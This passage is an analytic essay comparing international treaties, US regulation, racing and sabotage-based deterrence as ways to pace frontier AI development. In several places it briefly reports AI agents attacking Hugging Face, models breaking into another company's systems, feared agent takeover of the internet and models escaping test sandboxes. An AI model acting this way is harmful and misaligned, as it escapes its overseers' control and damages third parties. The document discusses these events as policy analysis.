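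MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft agreement limits computation instead of dangerous abilities. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain the model, but developers can estimate the computation before they start. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and calls its threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ operations are not enough to create one. It compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

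Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A cluster at the limit would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer would struggle to break the main cap with hardware it could legally keep outside those facilities. The technical body would coordinate efforts to track new chips from the factory onward and monitor the declared facilities, and the United States and China would also run their own checks. If inspectors could not determine what a facility's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch them off.

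Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers train models outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Each country would set up an agency to punish violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted areas.

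Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to the technology. Only parties could run large clusters, and exporters would normally have to refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone else. An outsider that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face the same penalties as a party that broke the rules.

Article XI gives a party accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its facilities as a last resort. The attacker must say publicly what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

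The council's consensus rule leaves a gap in enforcement against its own members. Surprise inspections and findings of violation both need the council's approval, and the draft makes no exception for cases against a council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still act alone under Article XII, with the council reviewing the attack afterward. Enforcement between the two leading countries would then depend on the kind of threat Barrett describes in the Great Lakes example, but made against a nuclear-armed rival. Such a threat may not be credible, so the agreement would be harder to enforce against the two countries that matter most than against everyone else.

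The remaining articles cover tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement now, and suggest building up to it through hotlines, notice of large training runs and joint trials of monitoring.

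### A concentration of coercive power

The agreement would give two governments a veto over advanced AI everywhere, along with powers to track chips, question scientists and attack facilities abroad. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path is more dangerous. A private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed the company, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. They also suggest limiting the new powers through shared control, narrow mandates and transparency.

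Their comparison assumes that a company could keep control of a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely. If they are right, the main reason to accept the agreement's powers is the risk of extinction, and the danger of a corporate dictatorship adds little. People who are more optimistic about control have more reason to worry about who would hold power, but they also have more remedies to choose from, including national laws that constrain companies without giving two governments authority over the rest of the world.

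### Falling compute needs

A fixed cap on training computation allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after about two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations while staying under the 10²⁴ cap. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year, in which case the same gain would take about seven months.

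The limit on chips would have to fall as well. If 16 chips were a safe limit today and the number of chips needed fell to a third each year, the limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Within about five years, it would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

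They answer that the agreement therefore has to restrict research as well as computation. They also set the cap low to leave some margin, and let the head of the technical body tighten it immediately, though the council has to approve the change within 30 days. Restrictions on research would slow the erosion if they worked, but the cap would then last only as long as the world could suppress new ideas, which are much easier to hide than data centers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

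The draft also relies on an assumption, made in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were asking for ways to pace automated AI development. If existing models can do much of the research that the agreement prohibits, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as how developers train new ones. Scher and colleagues recognize that this would be more invasive and cite it as a reason to act early.

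### No agreed test for ending the limit

The agreement has no end date, and its articles do not say what would justify lifting the cap. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions in the accompanying report: safety researchers should have a record of solving safety problems over several years, experts should agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project should carry out further development. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold. The Statement on Superintelligence also does not define a broad consensus or strong public support.

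Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the agreement should allow for a long halt that leaders could shorten later. Waiting to set a test for ending the halt is reasonable while nobody knows what a good test would measure. But a halt could delay the research needed to end it, because some safety problems may appear only in models more capable than the cap allows. The technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, though either the United States or China could veto them.

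The same veto applies to loosening the cap. If one government thought it was safe to resume and the other did not, the halt would continue, and the first could leave the agreement only by giving up the chips it would need to resume.

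## The case that the leading country can act through its own law

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China a veto over each other. An American law would need no Chinese consent, and it could bind most of the world's frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator can watch so few companies closely, and a new company cannot easily reach the frontier unnoticed.

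Such a law would also end much of the race among American companies. In a passage that appears in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation of every US frontier company the most effective way to slow down, because it covers even those that would not cooperate voluntarily. As long as their Chinese rivals are behind, American developers can spend extra time on safety without losing first place.

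The follower may also slow down when the leader does. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, argues that much of China's progress comes from distillation, meaning training on the outputs of American models, and from algorithms that American companies discovered. The group estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. *America First* draws a similar conclusion about open models from the rest of the world, but admits that this is speculation.

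Supporters of national action disagree about what would stop China from taking advantage of it. Dario Amodei would hold China back with export controls. Max Tegmark expects China to regulate its own companies for its own protection. Scott Alexander thinks the safety rules under discussion cost too little to affect the race.

### Spending part of the lead and guarding the rest

Amodei developed his plan over three essays in 2026. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they can fly. For each model above a compute threshold, qualified outsiders would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The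 government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

By September, Amodei thought companies also had to slow down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

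1. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with employee-like access examine how each company trains models as well as the finished models. The precedent is the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

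*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives more detail on the second and third steps. Amodei's preferred way to slow down is a set of checkpoints. For example, a model that could break out of the isolated environments companies commonly use for testing would need to have its alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) certified before release. Of the possible agreements with China, Amodei thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible. He expects testing through a global standards body to be hard to enforce, and considers a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles, on the edge of possible. He thinks a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

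In November, Amodei turned the domestic part of the plan into five principles for legislation:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and not only before releasing it.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or organizations they license would test models. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.
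3. Embedded evaluators. The law would require every frontier company to accept them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a powerful new model to develop a still more advanced one.
5. Pacing the frontier. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

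The wait would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. However fast its AI worked, a company could build at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, which would allow 26. A 60- to 90-day wait would therefore have little effect while each generation takes months to build, and much more if automation cut that to weeks. It would not limit how much more capable each generation could be.

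In September, Amodei had thought that limits on how companies use AI to build AI were easier to evade than checkpoints. The wait is such a limit, and embedded evaluators would have to make sure companies kept to it.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He also limits how far he would slow down because he fears a Chinese lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of models. Chhabra (2025), presenting Anthropic's position to the Senate, called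 access to chips and chipmaking equipment the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

The plan depends on the lead being long enough to make AI safe, and by Amodei's own figures it may be too short. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, Freedom Bunker reports, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using up the whole lead would provide a year at most. Export controls might lengthen it, and an American slowdown might slow China too. If neither happened, or if safety took decades, as MIRI thinks it might, the plan would fail.

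Guarding the lead could also make the third step harder. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reported that the state-backed newspaper called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to curb China's AI development. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that if China sees an overwhelming American lead coming, it could act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can. The two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that month, so export controls have not ruled out all cooperation.

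Critics at home worry more about who would benefit. The American Conservative argues that burdensome rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors. A framework Anthropic published in June partly answers this, since it would exempt most start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But the rules could still favor some large companies over others, particularly if officials used their power to block models for political reasons. In his June essay, Amodei called for safeguards against this but didn't explain in any detail how they would work.

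### A stricter American law

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States should do more than Amodei proposes. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Longer-lasting rules would then replace the pause.

One such rule would require each company to devote perhaps 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be helping its competitors.

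Another option would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, three times the upper end of Amodei's range. Eventually, the group would prefer that independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe and that the government limit that risk. This would reward companies for safer designs as well as for slowing down, but it would depend heavily on the assessors' judgment.

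To show how the maximum might work, the group supposes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that American regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. On those figures, regulation would greatly reduce the risk but still leave it far too high. The group would prefer an international agreement, which it thinks could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about a year from American law alone.

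### Each country regulating for its own protection

In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark rejects the idea that the United States should try to stay ahead of China in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. He criticizes what Amodei had called an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips, and use the resulting military and economic advantage to win over other countries.

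Tegmark calls the competition to build AGI a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building it than to controlling it. In a suicide race both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Self-interest alone would lead a country that accepted this argument to stop its own companies from building AGI.

Max Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could go "full steam ahead" with AI that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. They could not build AGI until they showed that they could control it. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour. The standards would apply to development as well as release, because a dangerous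 system might escape before anyone sold it.

National regulation can start without a treaty. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China have each acted alone, they will find it useful to align their standards and pressure countries with weaker ones. The result would resemble an international agreement, but each country would already have a reason to comply.

This works only if both governments believe that losing control of their own AGI is a greater danger than letting the other get ahead. A government that expects to control AGI will see itself in an arms race and act accordingly. The Straits Times quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins," which is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's view. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander says he thinks the Chinese government does not really believe in superintelligence.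 If so, it has less reason either to race toward superintelligence or to forbid it.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule more might want to keep China from winning the AI race even at a considerable risk of losing control.

The comparison with medicines also fails in an important way. A country with a good drug regulator can protect its patients from poor regulation elsewhere by keeping those countries' drugs out, but no country could keep out an uncontrolled AGI in the same way. Each government's safety would therefore depend partly on the other's self-interest.

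### Rules too cheap to decide the race

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States should stay ahead, and asks how much safety rules would reduce its lead. He considers two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal bill. They mainly require large companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and protect whistleblowers.

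He starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, which he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he supposes the work would cost a company $25 million. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the rules he expects campaigners to ask for next, such as independent audits and tracking the location of chips.

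Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he considered equal to a lead of one to two years. A 2% cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If equal proportional changes in compute are worth equal amounts of time, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

Selling China advanced American chips would matter far more. Alexander cites a projection that it could cut the tenfold advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would use up 70% of the lead, or roughly 8 to 17 months. He therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip exports.

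Safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. Securing companies' models makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal them, and chip tracking makes smuggling harder. Alexander also thinks modest rules now could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

The argument holds only while the rules remain light, and light rules may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists as an open question how far leading companies already do what a law would require. If they already run the required tests, the law puts little burden on them but also adds less safety.

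Stronger precautions also take time, which a percentage of the training budget doesn't measure. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month lead. The AI Futures Project's proposed split would leave companies only 5% of their computing power for improving capabilities. Alexander's figures are a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would make the United States lose the race to China, but they don't show that it could keep its lead under the rules it would need if AI proved hard to control.

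Alexander recognizes that campaigners may one day win rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially. He expects China to be able to compete seriously on compute by about 2035, and probably to have a large advantage after that. Even on his account, the United States can't count on always having a lead that would let it slow down.

### Preparing before deciding

The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, is less sure that the United States should slow down at all. Its August 2026 report finds good evidence that AI is doing more of the work of AI research, but less evidence that this is speeding up progress overall. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. A slowdown could also delay new medicines and economic growth. In their summary of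 the report, Fist and colleagues write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides."

They would therefore make any slowdown conditional on automated research crossing a danger threshold, and prepare for that possibility now. Each preparation has to meet five criteria. It should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
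- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be safe
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse

The report makes 23 recommendations on this basis. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year. Companies would have to disclose more about how they manage the risks of automated research, and agencies would strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Seven of the recommendations aim to extend the American lead, for example through tighter export controls, better protection against theft and enough electricity for data centers.

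Another six recommendations concern verification. They include building a data center whose activity outsiders could fully check, and finding ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing abroad without the other country's help. Better verification would help a national regulator supervise American companies and make a treaty easier to enforce, so the United States could fund it before choosing between the two routes. The report also recommends using talks with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability.

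This approach relies on the government recognizing the threshold and acting before the danger becomes severe. The Institute for Progress itself asks how much time continued exponential progress would leave policymakers to decide. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated coding, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones. It recommends trying a moderate slowdown immediately, for instance by reserving 5% to 20% of each company's compute for safety research, so that officials have some experience enforcing one before they need to enforce a larger one.

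## The case for relying on neither route

Regulation and treaties would slow the country in the lead, and some people think the delay would make the world less safe. One group wants the United States to stay as far ahead of China as it can and to deal with harm from AI mainly under existing law. Another expects any bid for dominance to provoke an attack, and would use the threat of sabotage to deter every country from making such a bid.

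### The argument for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the first argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). He thought "the free world's very survival" was at stake because China was still a serious competitor (reported in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

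If the worst outcome is an authoritarian rival winning the AI race, rules that slow the United States look like a mistake. They might not slow the rival, because its companies may not have to obey American law and its government may not keep to a treaty.

The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His reason was that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity."

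Kratsios was less hostile to domestic rules. Brookings notes that he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. The United States also signed the summit's declaration, as China did.

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. In May 2026, Trump scrapped a planned order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, then later signed a slimmed-down version. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September, Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president."

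Later that month, six technology executives signed a White House document called the Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI that surpasses humans at everything. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of checks in the accord: controls that monitor the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court.

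Trump's advisers are divided. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles often pushed for more scrutiny, and Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. The leading opponent of stricter rules was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs its technology advisory council.

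### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks argues that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself instead of the public. In October 2025, he accused the company of a strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In March 2026, he said Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips abroad (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

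By August, he was calling Amodei's proposed system of tests a "DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He said the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines take years, and that China would win if AI models had to wait in the same way. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting "pure regulatory capture."

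In response to the original charge, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that simple rules could exempt start-ups and benefit "the entire ecosystem," according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei told critics in August 2026 that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies. Even with exemptions for start-ups, a slow approval process could favor the large companies that are best able to wait.

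Sacks's own firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, Hindustan Times reported. Financial motives are a reason to examine both sides' claims closely, but they do not show whether a rule would reduce the risk.

In September, Sacks added that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need the government's help to slow down: "You guys are the frontier" (post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He said he would support them in slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but he opposed suspending antitrust law or letting their preferred evaluators police competitors.

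The two companies therefore still have to choose between losing business and risking an antitrust case. A voluntary delay would also give China as much time to catch up as a compulsory one of the same length. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that a Chinese model beat leading American ones in blind tests of front-end coding. If the American lead is that fragile, Sacks's position makes sense only if companies are better than regulators at judging when a delay is worth the time it gives China.

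### Liability instead of new rules

Sacks thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful. He wrote that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Criminal law also forbids hacking and making biological weapons, whether or not someone uses AI to do it.

Liability could, in principle, end a race between American companies. In the earlier example of two developers, skipping a round of safety tests won $2 billion of business and caused $10 billion of expected harm, most of it to the public. If courts made each developer pay for all the harm it caused, a developer that skipped the tests would gain $2 billion but expect to pay $10 billion, so both would run the tests without a regulator requiring it.

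Now suppose the $10 billion represents a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected bill falls to $0.5 billion, and even with the $1 billion of expected harm that it suffers directly, skipping the tests is again in its interest. Liability therefore works best for accidents whose damages a company could pay. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe, and it could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

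Criminal law has a different gap, because it usually depends on what a person intended, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their models to attack Hugging Face. The company's slowdown afterward supports Sacks's view that companies respond to their own mistakes, but responding afterward is not enough if the first serious mistake is irreversible. American courts would have as much trouble as an American regulator in reaching a careless Chinese developer.

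### The objection to treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, the policy researchers McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that an agreement would restrain the United States but not its rivals. They doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" AI means. They also expect governments to cheat when their security is at stake, which would let rivals catch up with or overtake the United States while it kept its word. They support talks about safety but not binding limits.

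McBride and Thierer's most practical concern is inspection. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, so inspectors can look for them. Checking an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would be reluctant to give. MIRI's draft avoids some of this difficulty by counting chips and computation, but McBride and Thierer point out that training costs are falling, which would weaken that approach too.

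The essay's claim that safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate substantially, and an agreement with good verification would not rely on China's word. The essay is even less convincing on the dangers of AI. It described AI as a help to cyber defense, but by the middle of 2026, models had found flaws that defenders had missed for decades and had broken into another company's systems.

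### Three replies to racing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, summarizes the policy of racing first and regulating later as "win first, tidy up later." Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only if three things are true: the lead lasts, safety rules would cause a serious delay, and arriving first brings more security than weak oversight takes away.

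He disputes all three. On one widely used ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite the American advantage in computing power. He writes that companies report good rules can make development smoother, and that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. Without oversight, dangerous capabilities would also spread to adversaries and terrorists. China regulates its companies too. Its 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a plan for blanket licensing but kept security assessments.

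The evidence about the lead gives good reason not to expect a permanent advantage, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmless, since a lead of a few months is also easy to lose. Abiri's argument about delay is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules rather than frontier AI.

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions but argue that these assumptions make the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed state, China would have reason to attack an American project before it finished. If Chinese spies could steal the results, China could keep up and the United States would gain little from racing. If they couldn't, China would be more tempted to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more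 likely to become a war.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers even if the United States avoided war. For one country to gain a decisive advantage before others could react, AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over other Americans, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

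They admit that racing can still be rational for a government that cares mainly about its own survival. In their example, the United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, building it is the better choice. Not building it becomes the better choice if American restraint or an agreement can bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

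Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint could have that effect, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. Writing in July 2025, they saw no good evidence that China was already racing toward AGI. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

They also argue that technical safety work would leave most of the danger in place. Besides AI that escapes control, they list deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 23%. Eliminating the risk of AI escaping control would reduce that only to about 19%. Addressing the other risks depends on laws, institutions and diplomacy, which take more time than a race would allow.

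A race would also weaken the technical work. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrived.

These arguments are strongest against people who, like Aschenbrenner, expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world. Sacks is more skeptical of the danger. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic." Trump has said that AI will not take over the world. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology has less reason to fear a race, but also less reason to treat second place as a disaster. Bauschard adds that a better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers, so supporters of racing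 need to explain which capability would let China dominate and why other countries could not counter it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also rejects a race for dominance. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They think a treaty without verification or the threat of force would fail because each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect an American crash program to fail too, because China would act before it succeeded.

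"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on nuclear deterrence. If one country tries to build superintelligence, it may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have good reason to stop the project. If every government expects the others to sabotage such a project, none has much reason to start one.

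Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the main powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to be the default. For deterrence to stay stable, governments would need, among other things, to see what their rivals are doing, through spying or inspections, and to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually inspect a site and report only whether it was complying, to protect its secrets.

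Second, the projects have to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a large data center deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could reach it. They suggest that governments agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

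Third, the threats have to be credible and clear. Each government should know what would provoke an attack and how far the other might go. Building data centers away from cities would reduce deaths if deterrence failed, and controls on chip smuggling would keep the technology from groups that might ignore the threat.

MAIM is compatible with both regulation and agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues support light domestic rules, such as mandatory testing, and expect the fear of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspections. MIRI's draft treaty would also permit sabotage as a last resort. Unlike the treaty, MAIM could begin before any country signed an agreement, so the leading country's safety from its rival would not depend on consent.

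### Whether deterrence would hold

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence would hold for long, because better training methods and chips would eventually let developers do without the giant data centers that make good targets. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades. They hope it would buy time for better verification and calmer relations, after which countries could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. That would make deterrence a temporary step toward an international agreement.

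A more serious objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Developers may use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, leaving missiles as the only reliable way to stop them. A government could also attack a data center because it mistakenly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They recommend better cyber weapons and a clear ladder of escalation so that governments need not resort to missiles. Those measures might reduce the danger, but a clear ladder does not help a government that is wrong about what its rival is doing.

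Deterrence also requires leaders to think that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, and to believe that their rivals think so too. A government that considers these fears overblown may not expect anyone to start a conflict over a training run. By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of building new models, yet the companies continued. Either rival governments did not yet see this as a bid for superintelligence, or the threat of sabotage was too weak to stop it.

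Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not completely reject deterrence, because they cannot tell whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause a nuclear war. They would take deterrence more seriously if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, was close.

### Evidence that would favor each side

The case for staying ahead would be stronger if China sped up when American companies slowed down, or if a lead of a few months produced a military advantage that China could not counter, and weaker if China matched American restraint. The White House accord also tests whether companies can police themselves. If an auditor finds a serious problem and the company delays a valuable model without a legal order, that would support Sacks. Releasing the model anyway would strengthen the case for a law.

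The best evidence for deterrence would be that a government could identify a dangerous project abroad and that a rival had stopped one because it feared sabotage. Evidence that a developer could hide such a project, or rebuild it within weeks of an attack, would count heavily against relying on the threat of sabotage.

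## When restraint is in a country's own interest

People who favor treaties, national laws or racing have different expectations of how a rival would respond if the leading country slowed down. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has names for three possible situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would use the time to overtake, so the countries need enforcement. In a stag hunt, the rival would slow down too, but only if it trusted the leader not to speed up again, so the countries need assurance. In harmony, the rival would slow down whatever the leader did, because it feared what its own developers could build, so the countries need no agreement.

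### Three games

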